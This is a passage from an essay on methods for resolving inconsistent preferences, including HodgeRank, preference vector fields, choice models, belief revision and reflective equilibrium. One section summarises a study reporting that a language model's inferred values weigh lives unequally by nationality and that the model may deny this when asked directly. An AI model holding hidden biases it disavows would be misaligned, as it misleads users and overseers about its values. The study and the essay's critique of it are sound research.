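4. The score differences are therefore 2 − 5/3 = 1/3 for P over Q, 1/3 for Q over R, and 1 − 5/3 = −2/3 for R over P.

Scores of 1/3 for P, 0 for Q and −1/3 for R have these differences. Adding the same number to all three scores would not change the differences.

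The result is P, Q, R again, but the scores explain very little of what Ana said. Her squared strengths add up to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the squared leftovers add up to 3 × (5/3)² = 25/3. So 25/27 of the total, or about 93 per cent, is cyclic, and only 2/27 supports the ranking. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the leftover as a "certificate of reliability" for the scores. The scores account for most of the data when the leftover is small, but when it is large, they think that no ranking is reasonable. By that standard, P, Q, R is the best fit to Ana's judgements but not a reasonable ranking.

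The ranking is also sensitive to the strength of a single judgement. If the judgement that R is better than P has strength x instead of 1, the scores are (2 − x)/3 for P, 0 for Q and (x − 2)/3 for R. At x = 2 all three jobs tie. At x = 3 HodgeRank gives the ranking R, Q, P, which matches the ranking by pay and reverses two of Ana's three judgements. If she chose her numbers casually, we should hesitate to base advice on them.

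Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute differences instead of the squared differences, which makes the result less sensitive to one extreme answer. In Ana's case, this wouldn't choose between the six rankings. The leftovers always add up to 5, so any scores that leave no negative leftover give the same minimum sum, and each ranking has such scores.

### Locating the inconsistency

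Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles needn't be errors. With many options, it helps to know where the cycles are. Gourmets' judgements might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all of the gourmets prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. If a longer list had cycles only among items ranked close together, we could trust the order of its 4th, 60th and 100th items, but not that of its 27th, 28th and 29th.

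HodgeRank looks for cycles of three by adding up the strengths around each triangle of options, as in step 2 above. Jiang and colleagues call this total the curl. If the person has compared every pair and the curl of every triangle is zero, some set of scores fits the strengths exactly. If some comparisons are missing, the test can miss a longer cycle, such as one through six options in which no three form an inconsistent triangle. HodgeRank therefore divides the leftover into a local part, which comes from triangles, and a global part, which comes from longer loops.

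Exchange rates can be treated the same way, with the logarithm of each rate as a strength. The curl is then zero when nobody can profit by changing money from one currency to a second, then a third, and back to the first. If every pair of currencies trades directly, this is also the condition for each currency to have a single price that explains all the rates.

### Comparison with the fewest-changes method

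HodgeRank is much faster than counting changes. As niplav notes, its number of steps grows only with the cube of the number of options, whereas finding the nearest ranking is NP-hard. This makes HodgeRank practical for very large datasets. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) describes a variant that ranked 17,770 films using about 100 million ratings from Netflix viewers.

HodgeRank also produces just one set of scores, as long as the comparisons link all the options directly or through other options. However, options can have the same score. If we give all of Ana's preferences among P, Q, R and T a strength of 1, R and T tie for first place and P and Q tie for last, whereas the fewest-changes method returns R, T, P, Q. When a person has made no judgements at all, HodgeRank gives every option the same score. This arguably reflects the lack of judgements better than a list of all n! possible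 rankings, but it gives no more guidance.

Neither method always preserves the consistent parts of someone's preferences. niplav compared them on small diagrams with equal strengths and found that the fewest-changes method preserved more on average. In one diagram, HodgeRank reversed the only consistent part. niplav conjectures that HodgeRank, like the fewest-changes method, always keeps one group of options above another if the person prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second. The conjecture holds for every diagram with up to five options and for random samples of diagrams with up to thirteen.

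With unequal strengths, HodgeRank can fail even when the judgements contain no cycle. Suppose Ana had preferred P to Q by 1, P to R by 1, and Q to R by 10. These judgements fit the ranking P, Q, R. But HodgeRank gives P a score of 2/3, Q a score of 3 and R a score of −11/3, so P drops to second place even though she preferred it to both of the others.

This happens because HodgeRank uses a stricter standard of consistency, which requires strengths to add up along a chain. Someone who prefers P to Q by 1 and Q to R by 10 has to prefer P to R by 11. That requirement is reasonable if the numbers are measurements, as exchange rates are, but if they are rough impressions, it is a poor reason to overturn a verdict that conflicts with no other verdict. Penalising each reversal by its strength avoids this problem, since a ranking that requires no reversals always has a penalty of zero.

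### Preferences as a field of arrows

HodgeRank needs a list of separate options. Michael Aird, working from ideas by Justin Shovelain, applied the same approach to options that vary continuously. Each point on their map is a possible situation, with wealth on one axis and security on the other, for instance. An arrow at each point shows which way the person would like to move from there, and its length shows how strongly. The arrows form a vector field. In Aird's example the arrows are longest where security is low, and they turn towards wealth as security increases.

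If the person's preferences are consistent, the arrows point uphill on a landscape whose height is their utility. Curl means that no such landscape exists. Let w be wealth and s be security, and suppose that a person's desire for a little more wealth has strength s, while their desire for a little more security has strength 2w. Now take them around a square:

1. Wealth rises from 0 to 1 while security is 0. They gain nothing.
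2. Security rises from 0 to 1 while wealth is 1. They gain 2.
3. Wealth falls from 1 to 0 while security is 1. They lose 1.
4. Security falls from 1 to 0 while wealth is 0. They lose nothing.

They are back where they started but 1 unit better off by their own judgement, which no utility function allows. The curl measures this gain per unit of area. Here it is the rate at which the desire for security grows with wealth, minus the rate at which the desire for wealth grows with security, or 2 − 1 = 1.

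Aird suggests removing the curl with the Helmholtz decomposition, a theorem from physics that splits a field into a part with no curl, which would yield a utility function, and a part with no sources or sinks. Aird and Shovelain hadn't done this, and the theorem in its usual form applies to smooth fields that fade quickly with distance, while preferences may not fade this way. Zero curl guarantees a utility function only if the map has no holes, because preferences can form an inconsistent loop around a hole, much as they can around missing comparisons in HodgeRank.

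We first have to decide how to draw the arrows, since we usually know someone's preferences at only a few points. Aird describes Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If she cares only about weight and sportiness, we can place the four cars on a map and sketch a field that roughly fits her preferences. We can then use the sketch to predict what she would want in place of a car she has never seen. But many other fields would fit the same four preferences and give different predictions.

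A reader who had thought of a similar model objected to removing the curl. If the points are states of the world, there is nothing wrong with wanting to move in a circle or a spiral. For example, a person might want to move to the city after a year in the country, and back again a year later. If the points are entire histories of the world, a circular preference would be inconsistent, but then it is unclear what the arrows represent, because nobody moves from one history to another.

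### Why gambles are harder

niplav also tried to use weighted arrows for preferences over gambles. If a person's strengths add up along every chain, they define a utility for each outcome, and expected utility then ranks all the gambles. The difficulty is in representing someone whose preferences over gambles are inconsistent to begin with. niplav gives an example with two outcomes, α and β:

| Gamble | Chance of α | Chance of β |
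|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The person prefers gamble 2 to gamble 1, but gamble 3 to gamble 4. Suppose we draw an arrow from α to β with strength d. Then gamble 2 should beat gamble 1 by 0.5d, and gamble 4 should beat gamble 3 by 0.4d. So d would have to be positive to match the first preference and negative to match the second. Drawing an arrow each way would record that the preferences conflict, but we couldn't work out from the two arrows which gambles the person preferred.

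The Allais choices raise the same difficulty. Replacing F₁ with G₁ adds 0.10 to the chance of 500 million, takes 0.11 from the chance of 100 million and adds 0.01 to the chance of nothing. Replacing F₂ with G₂ makes the same changes, so arrows between the three prizes must favour both replacements or neither.

We could instead draw arrows between the gambles themselves. But even two outcomes produce infinitely many gambles, and a person's preferences among them might not follow any pattern that anyone could write down. niplav found no way to make arbitrary preferences among gambles consistent.

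An earlier draft by niplav mentions another possibility, a vector field on the space of gambles. With three outcomes, this space is a triangle with a guaranteed outcome at each corner and the gambles in between. Removing curl would not be enough to make the field fit expected utility. Under expected utility, a given shift in the probabilities has the same value wherever it starts, so the arrows must be identical across the whole triangle. But the usual Allais answers can be part of a complete and transitive ranking, whose arrows may vary from place to place without any curl, so a method that only removed curl would leave those answers unchanged.

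### When the options themselves change

Preferences can also become inconsistent because a person's picture of the world changes. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the full version of niplav's work, gives this as one reason to study the subject. For example, a woman who values the continuation of her life may read philosophical arguments about teleportation and about people splitting in two. She may no longer be sure what "continuation" means, but she probably won't stop caring about survival. She will try to carry the value over to her new way of thinking. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, a term de Blanc introduced in 2011.

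niplav's method starts by stating how far each old option turned out to be each of the new ones. In the example, someone prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, and then learns a better classification:

| | Mammals | Insects | Birds | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Air animals | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Water animals | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

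To find how much an old preference contributes to a new one, we multiply its strength by the two shares involved. Suppose the strengths are 1 for land over air, 1 for air over water and 2 for land over water. (niplav's printed strengths are 1, 2 and 1, where the first two don't add up to the third, but they lead to the same ranking.) The preference for land over air contributes 0.5 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.225 to mammals over insects. Because some mammals fly or swim, all three old preferences also contribute to insects over mammals, by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.045, a total of 0.195. The person therefore prefers mammals to insects by 0.225 − 0.195 = 0.03.

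Doing this for every pair and applying HodgeRank gives insects a score of 0.375, mammals 0.3, birds 0 and fish −0.675. Insects come first, even though the direct comparison slightly favours mammals, because insects beat fish by a wider margin than mammals do. The new preferences contain no cycle, so a method that penalises reversals would keep mammals first instead of insects.

Changing the categories also loses some information. The person used to prefer land mammals to whales, but both are now simply mammals, and the new categories can't express a preference between them. niplav also shows that applying HodgeRank after each of two changes can give a different result from applying it once at the end. For example, if an option turns out not to exist, every preference that involved it is lost. Two other options that the person had compared only with the missing one can then no longer be ranked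 against each other, unless HodgeRank had already ranked them.

The method also needs someone to supply the table of shares. De Blanc's own approach works out the correspondence by comparing the old and new models' predictions of how actions will change the world, but it is impractical for large models.

### Treating contradictions as noise

HodgeRank measures how cyclic a set of judgements is but doesn't say how the cycles arose. Statistical models of choice treat them as noise around a stable set of values. In the model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each option x has an average value μ(x), and its value at any moment varies around that average in a bell-shaped distribution with variance σ²(x). The person chooses whichever option has the higher value at the time. If the variations are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

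P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the person chooses the better option 76 per cent of the time. Mistakes are therefore common between similar options and rare between very different ones, unlike the fixed 10 per cent error rate considered earlier.

The Bradley–Terry model is similar but simpler. It gives each option a score and makes the log odds of a choice equal to the difference between two scores:

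ln( P(x ≻ y) / P(y ≻ x) ) = s(x) − s(y).

Jiang and colleagues list log odds as one way to turn repeated choices into strengths for HodgeRank. Log odds at least have a definite meaning, unlike the numbers Ana made up.

Both models assume that a ranking exists. An option with a higher average or score wins more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle. Take the earlier example in which Ana answered each question ten times. The Bradley–Terry scores that make her answers most probable are about 0.41 for P, −0.14 for Q and −0.28 for R. The table compares her answers with the model's predictions:

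| Choice | Ana | Model |
|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 90% | 63% |
| Q over R | 80% | 53% |
| R over P | 60% | 33% |

The model's predictions are 27 points too low on all three, so it spreads the cycle equally across them, as HodgeRank did. The scores alone give an orderly ranking with P on top, and the cycle shows up only in the model's poor fit.

### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 AI language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and used the proportion of answers favouring each outcome as the probability that the model would choose it. Since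 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on the outcomes they had compared least and on pairs with similar fitted values.

More capable models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. In more capable models, the fitted utilities also better predicted choices not used in the fitting, and the value of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent value systems.

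The results are good evidence that one ordering summarises most of the choices, but the method helps produce some of that order. Requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" rules out the answer that two outcomes are incomparable. If the model always answers "A", whatever the options, averaging over both orders of presentation makes it look indifferent. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive across different versions of the same question, so the method can't account for all of their consistency.

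The most striking claims in "Utility Engineering" depend on the strength of preferences as well as their order. The paper reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this rate without asking GPT-4o about the trade directly. They fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to its utilities for different numbers of lives in each country, then calculated which numbers had equal utility. If two curves have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a = 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 1.6 gives five to one. A fairly small error in the fitted utilities can therefore double or halve the rate, even if it leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged.

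Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. That answer would contradict the priorities they inferred from its particular choices, and fitting a utility function to those choices can't determine whether the answer or the priorities should be revised.

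## Revising principles and judgements together

Ranking methods treat each judgement as a separate verdict on a pair of options. But people also hold general principles, and one principle can imply verdicts on many pairs. Someone who reverses one verdict may have to give up the principle behind it, which would affect many other cases. Or they may keep the principle and change several verdicts to fit it. They need a method that can revise principles and judgements together.

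### The Mere Addition Paradox

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a famous conflict of this kind, which arises when we compare three possible populations. In the version below, welfare is a number that measures how well someone's life goes, and any life with welfare above zero is worth living.

| Outcome | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
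| A | 10 million at 10 | 100 million | 10 |
| A+ | 10 million at 10 and 10 million at 4 | 140 million | 7 |
| B | 20 million at 8 | 160 million | 8 |

A+ contains the same 10 million well-off people as A, plus 10 million others who have no contact with them. Many people find all four of these claims plausible:

- **Addition:** A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have lives worth living, and their existence harms nobody.
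- **Levelling:** B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, but more welfare in total, and everyone has an equal share.
- **Quality:** A is better than B. Everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.
- **Transitivity:** "Better than" carries over along a chain of outcomes.

The four claims contradict one another:

1. By Quality, A is better than B.
2. By Levelling, B is better than A+.
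3. By Transitivity, A is therefore better than A+.
4. So A+ is worse than A, which contradicts Addition.

Calling A and A+ incomparable doesn't help, because step 3 ranks one above the other. But giving up any one of the four claims is enough to make the rest consistent:

| Claim given up | A way for the other three to hold |
|---|---|
| Addition | A is best, then B, then A+ |
| Levelling | A+ is best, then A, then B |
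| Quality | B is best, then A+, then A |
| Transitivity | B beats A+, A+ beats A, and A beats B |

Suppose someone goes slightly further than Addition and prefers A+ to A. Her preferences form a cycle like Ana's, so the fewest-changes method returns the first three rows as a tie. It leaves out the fourth row, giving up transitivity, although some philosophers think we should do that.

The method also counts each reversal as a change to one pair, which hides how much else would have to change. Addition follows from a general principle that adding people with lives worth living never makes an outcome worse, as long as nobody else is worse off. Levelling follows from a principle that a population with more welfare and more equality is better than another of the same size. Someone who gives up Quality to keep these principles will soon face the same choice again. Adding 20 million people at welfare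 3 to B raises total welfare from 160 to 220 million. C has 40 million people at welfare 6, for a total of 240 million. By the same principles, C is better than B, provided she can rank all these outcomes. If she keeps repeating the argument, she must eventually rank an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above A, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

If she gave up Addition, she would also have to accept that the existence of happy people who harm nobody can make the world worse.

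### Choosing what to give up last

Logicians study this kind of choice as belief revision. They represent what someone believes as a set of sentences and ask how the set should change when a sentence enters or leaves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the dominant theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

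Someone who stops believing a sentence p may have to give up other beliefs too, because those beliefs may still imply p. The AGM model therefore uses the largest subsets of the original beliefs that don't imply p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines these as subsets that would imply p if any other original belief were added back. When p is a contradiction, these are the maximal consistent subsets of the original set. The claims in the Mere Addition Paradox have four such subsets, each containing three of the claims.

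Logic alone doesn't favour any of the four subsets. A cautious response would be to keep only the claims common to all four, but this leaves nothing, since each claim is missing from one of them. To do better, we need an order of entrenchment, which ranks the claims by how reluctant a person would be to give them up. If someone's order, from most to least entrenched, is Transitivity, Levelling, Quality, Addition, she should give up Addition. If Quality and Addition tied for last place, she could keep Transitivity and Levelling and suspend judgement on the other two.

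Entrenchment is different from the strength of a preference. Someone may only slightly prefer 11 dollars to 10 and yet be more certain of that than of almost anything else. If reversals were penalised according to the strength of the preference reversed, this preference would be one of the first to be given up, while an order of entrenchment would protect it.

The AGM model normally starts with consistent beliefs and then adds a new one. Suppose a student accepts Addition, Levelling and Transitivity, which together imply that A is not better than B. She then thinks about A and B directly and becomes convinced of Quality. To revise her beliefs, she first gives up at least one of Addition, Levelling and Transitivity, so that the rest no longer imply that Quality is false, and then adds Quality. The model keeps the new belief, so a student who started with Quality and met Addition last would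 have to keep Addition instead. If we use this model to reconstruct someone's priorities, the result can therefore depend on the order in which they met the cases.

### Applying belief revision to preferences

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson extended the AGM approach to preferences in 1995. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, explains it with a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying two of the menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To stay consistent, she has to change at least one other preference:

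| New ranking | Other preferences reversed | Distance from the old ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan over Bangladeshi | 4 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Bangladeshi over Chinese | 4 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | Both | 6 |

The distance is the same as niplav's, so a reversal counts as 2. In Hansson's model, the revised ranking is the nearest one that includes the new preference, and here two rankings tie for nearest. The diner can also protect some preferences, in which case the model minimises changes to those first and uses the total number of changes only to break ties.

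Knowing which option has moved would also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better. The sentence "she now prefers Chinese to Afghan" doesn't specify which food the diner has changed her mind about. If she has discovered that Chinese food is better than she thought, only its position should change, which gives Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If the Afghan food has disappointed her, the result should be Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan.

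Grüne-Yanoff adds that the changes a person must make depend on which options she has already compared. Two diners, for example, prefer both Afghan and Chinese food to Bangladeshi. One has never compared Afghan with Chinese, and the other prefers Afghan to Chinese. Both then come to prefer Bangladeshi to Afghan. The first diner now ranks Chinese first, Bangladeshi second and Afghan third, and needs no further changes. The second now has a cycle and must give up either her preference for Afghan over Chinese or her preference for Chinese over Bangladeshi.

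Reasons can also link preferences in ways that a count of changes misses. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, a diner who turns against one may have reason to rank the Chinese restaurant above both. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Hansson's model can't easily express a rule such as "if this preference changes, that one must change too".

### An algorithm for minimal preference change

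Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, describe a fast method for simple preferences of the form "X is better than Y". It includes every preference that follows by transitivity, whether or not the person has thought about it. Their example is Alice, who ranks four fruits: apples, pears, oranges, bananas. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer bananas to apples. The method works as follows:

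1. Identify the old preference that contradicts the new one. Here it is apples over bananas.
2. Find every fruit between the two. Pears and oranges are both worse than apples and better than bananas, so each would allow Alice to derive apples over bananas again.
3. Break each of these chains by removing the preference for the middle fruit over bananas. This removes pears over bananas and oranges over bananas.
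4. Remove apples over bananas itself. Alice has now lost three preferences and keeps the ranking apples, pears, oranges.
5. Add bananas over apples, along with everything that follows from it. The new ranking is bananas, apples, pears, oranges.

Alechina and colleagues prove that no method can remove fewer preferences than steps 1 to 4 do, because any method must remove at least one preference for each fruit in the middle, plus the original preference. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of options.

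However, Alice could also remove just three preferences in other ways. In step 3, she could instead remove her preferences for apples over pears and apples over oranges, which leads to the ranking pears, oranges, bananas, apples. Or she could remove apples over pears and oranges over bananas, which leads to pears, bananas, apples, oranges. The algorithm always breaks the chains in the same way. That way makes sense here because the news was about bananas, but it would make less sense if Alice had read that apples were bad for her.

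Removing several preferences at once is much harder than removing one. Suppose someone ranks apples above pears and pears above oranges, and wants to stop preferring apples to either of the others. She need only remove those two preferences, but if she runs the algorithm first for apples over oranges, it also removes pears over oranges, so she loses all three. To avoid removing more than she needs to, she has to choose each removal with the others in mind. Alechina and colleagues show that finding the smallest change for an arbitrary set of preferences is NP-hard. This is a serious limitation when people revise principles, because abandoning a principle often means withdrawing many preferences together.

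### Reflective equilibrium

Belief revision requires an order of entrenchment but doesn't explain how someone should arrive at one. It also doesn't involve looking for new principles that might explain the judgements a person keeps. Philosophers often try to do both with a method called reflective equilibrium. We start with our judgements, look for principles that account for them, revise the judgements that don't fit, and then reconsider the principles. We stop when the principles and judgements fit each other.

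Nelson Goodman first proposed the idea to explain how we can justify rules of logical and scientific inference (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). He thought we reject a rule if it permits inferences we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. John Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" and used it to support his theory of justice.

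Judgements can be particular or general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes judgements, which are views a person actually holds, from principles, which are proposed representations of that person's outlook. So someone may begin with a firm belief in equality as well as verdicts on A, A+ and B.

### A formal model

Critics have long complained that talk of "fit" and "equilibrium" is too vague to rule anything out. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a model that a computer can run. The model contains a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The theory's content is everything that follows from those principles.

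Three scores measure how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

- **Account:** how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person hasn't accepted.
- **Systematicity:** how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- **Faithfulness:** how far the commitments preserve the initial ones. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that the person drops or denies, but none for new commitments.

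If N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one, the formulas are:

account = 1 − (total penalty / N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)²

faithfulness = 1 − (total penalty / N)²

The overall score is a weighted average of three measures. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

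The model starts from the initial commitments and selects the theory with the highest overall score. It then holds that theory fixed and selects the commitments with the highest score. These two steps alternate until neither changes anything. The process always stops because the score rises with each change and there are only finitely many combinations.

Beisbart and colleagues tested this on seven abstract sentences whose logical relations happen to fit the Mere Addition Paradox. One sentence can be read as the average principle, that the outcome with higher average welfare is better, and another as the total principle, that the outcome with higher total welfare is better. Both principles imply Levelling. The average principle also implies Quality and contradicts Addition, while the total principle implies Addition and contradicts Quality. The remaining two sentences, X and Y, concern other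 matters, and X follows only from the average principle and Y only from the total principle.

Suppose someone starts with Addition, Levelling, Quality, X and Y. In the corresponding run, the model went through these steps (the scores follow from the formulas):

| Step | Change | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts a theory with two principles, the total principle and X | 0.970 |
| 2 | Rejects Quality and accepts everything the theory implies | 0.987 |
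| 3 | Drops X from the theory | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops X from her commitments | 0.992 |

After that, nothing changes. She has given up Quality and X, and the total principle accounts for all her remaining commitments.

X enters the theory in step 1 and leaves in step 3 because the formula for account squares the penalties. At first the theory fits her commitments badly, so leaving X unexplained would lower the overall score by 0.030, while having one principle instead of two would raise it by only 0.011. Once the rest fits, leaving X unexplained lowers the score by just 0.007, so the simpler theory scores higher.

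The average principle with Y would have scored just as well in step 1, and the model broke the tie at random. The same person could therefore have ended up with the average principle, keeping Quality and rejecting Addition. Either way she keeps Levelling, since both principles imply it. If she had rejected Addition from the start, the average principle would have had the highest score, with no tie. Particular judgements can also overturn a principle. Someone who begins with the total principle, Levelling, Quality and X gives up the total principle, because the average principle accounts for the other three.

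### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95 per cent of the runs, it stopped at a combination with the highest possible score. In three quarters of those runs, the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they kept the original four examples but varied the weights at random, 88 per cent of runs reached the highest score, and 65 per cent of those ended in full equilibrium.

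These results show that the method can be stated consistently and usually reaches its own target, but not that the target is good. They also come from a list of only seven sentences. The model searches every possible theory at each step, whereas people tend to make small adjustments. It also treats all commitments as equally firm, although Beisbart and colleagues say weights would be easy to add. Weights would let someone protect Quality more than X, much as an order of entrenchment does.

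Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, numerically examined models based on this one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model to study communities whose members each reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how its members deliberated.

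This matters for inferring priorities as well as for agreement between people. If one set of judgements can lead to several equilibria, we can't pick one and say it was the person's real hierarchy all along.

### Bad judgements in, bad principles out

Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs cohere doesn't justify them unless some were credible to begin with. A set of prejudices can be perfectly coherent. In the formal model, someone whose initial commitments are exactly what one principle implies gets the maximum score of 1 and never has to change anything, however bad the principle is.

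In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), Peter Singer suggested that many of our judgements are left over from discarded religions or from customs that once helped a group survive. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he argued that we recoil from pushing a man in front of a trolley because our ancestors evolved to react strongly to violence at close range. If so, a theory that treats pushing the man differently from flipping a switch to divert the trolley may be preserving an accident of evolution.

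One reply is to filter the judgements first. Rawls proposed relying only on considered judgements, which exclude those we make when upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. This removes some errors, but a calm and disinterested person can still be prejudiced. A stronger reply is to seek what Norman Daniels called wide reflective equilibrium, in which principles must also fit our background theories, such as those from psychology and history. Singer's account of why we object to pushing the man could then be a reason to discount that judgement. Critics can answer that the background theories may be mistaken too, but this is true of any method that relies on what we already believe.

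Brandt also thought reflective equilibrium was too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, and small differences can matter. In the example above, raising the weight on faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowering the weight on systematicity to 0.53 would make the person keep X, even though her theory doesn't explain it. Nobody has shown which weights are correct, so by replying this way they concede that the method is incomplete.

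The objection is also less serious if we only want to know what someone's priorities are. Racist judgements are good evidence of a person's priorities, even though they are poor evidence about justice. But effects of wording and order distort our picture of both the person and morality.

### Fitting every intuition

The philosopher Nick Beckstead warned in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), that making a moral theory match every intuition is like overfitting in statistics. A complicated curve can pass through every data point but predict badly because it also fits the errors.

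For example, suppose the true strength of someone's objection to a harm is twice the number of people it affects. Accurate answers for one, two and three people would be 2, 4 and 6, but she overstates the middle one and says 2, 5 and 6. The simplest curve through all three points, a parabola, predicts 5 for four people. The best-fitting straight line misses all three of her answers but predicts about 8.3, much closer to the correct 8. In the same way, a simple principle that conflicts with a few intuitions may be a better guide than a complicated one that matches them all. Someone who accepts this may be more willing to give up Quality if it is the only obstacle to an otherwise successful principle.

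Reflective equilibrium allows us to leave some judgements unfitted, and the formal model's systematicity score discourages fitting them all. Even if we ignored transitivity, a theory that simply listed Addition, Levelling, Quality, X and Y as five separate principles would score only 0.82 at the first step, compared with 0.97 for the selected theory. But the penalty for complexity has to match the amount of error in the judgements. If it is too high, we will dismiss judgements that reflect something the person cares about. Kagan's point that moral factors can interact suggests that an accurate theory might have to be fairly complicated.

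Statisticians check for overfitting by fitting a curve to some of the data and testing it on the rest. We can do the same with a person's priorities, by deriving a hierarchy from half of their judgements and checking how well it predicts the other half. If the aim is to find the correct moral theory, it is less clear what would count as a test, since the judgements we held back might also be wrong. Simplicity also offers little protection when the errors all point the same way. If everyone exaggerates the badness of physical contact, a simple theory can fit that bias as easily as a complicated one, and it will predict further judgements well because they share the bias.

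## Preferences about preferences

When two principles scored equally well, the computer model of reflective equilibrium chose between them at random. Most people wouldn't want to leave that choice to chance. They may already have a view about which of their preferences they would rather not have, or about how to settle a conflict between them. These views are meta-preferences, and they come in several kinds.

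### Wanting a different desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. She wants the second desire to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives a more ordinary example: "I want to want to concentrate on my work." People also express second-order volitions when they say "I wish I didn't want this."

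A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to the Stanford Humanities Center's *Preferences among preferences*, he wanted to feel the longing their song causes, but he didn't want to give in to it.

Frankfurt compared the unwilling addict with a "wanton" who has the same two desires but doesn't care which one wins. This difference is important for inferring priorities because only the unwilling addict has given us a reason to discount her desire for the drug.

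### Ranking possible preferences

Richard Jeffrey described a more general kind of meta-preference in *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). His example is a smoker who would prefer not to prefer smoking. If S is smoking and N is not smoking, she has the preference S ≻ N but would rather have N ≻ S. In the 1970s, Amartya Sen applied the idea to whole rankings and called a ranking of possible preference rankings a meta-ranking. If Ana said "I wish I cared about pay as much as my sister does", she would be placing the ranking R, Q, P above P, Q, R, even if she had no craving to resist.

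Someone can even prefer having no preference. The Stanford Humanities Center quotes a detective in a China Miéville novel whose assistant reminds him how he likes his coffee. He agrees, but says that more than he likes it that way, he doesn't care.

It is puzzling that Jeffrey's smoker wants to prefer not smoking. If she really considers smoking better, that preference would lead her to do what she considers worse. One answer is that preferences matter apart from the choices they lead to. For example, a craving can be unpleasant even for someone who satisfies it. Another answer is that what she prefers as she lights a cigarette differs from her overall evaluation. If the second answer is right, her meta-preference is evidence that her preference for smoking is a mistake.

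### Preferring a way to settle conflicts

A person can also have a preference about how to make decisions, such as "When my head and my heart disagree, I go with my head" or "I never decide anything important on the day." Neither determines which particular preference the person should give up. Someone who goes with their head might give up a preference for a job in one case and for a house in another.

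People's statements about all these kinds of meta-preference can be misleading. A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want to smoke" may be reporting what she wants, or she may only think it is a good thing to say.

### Combining preferences on the same level

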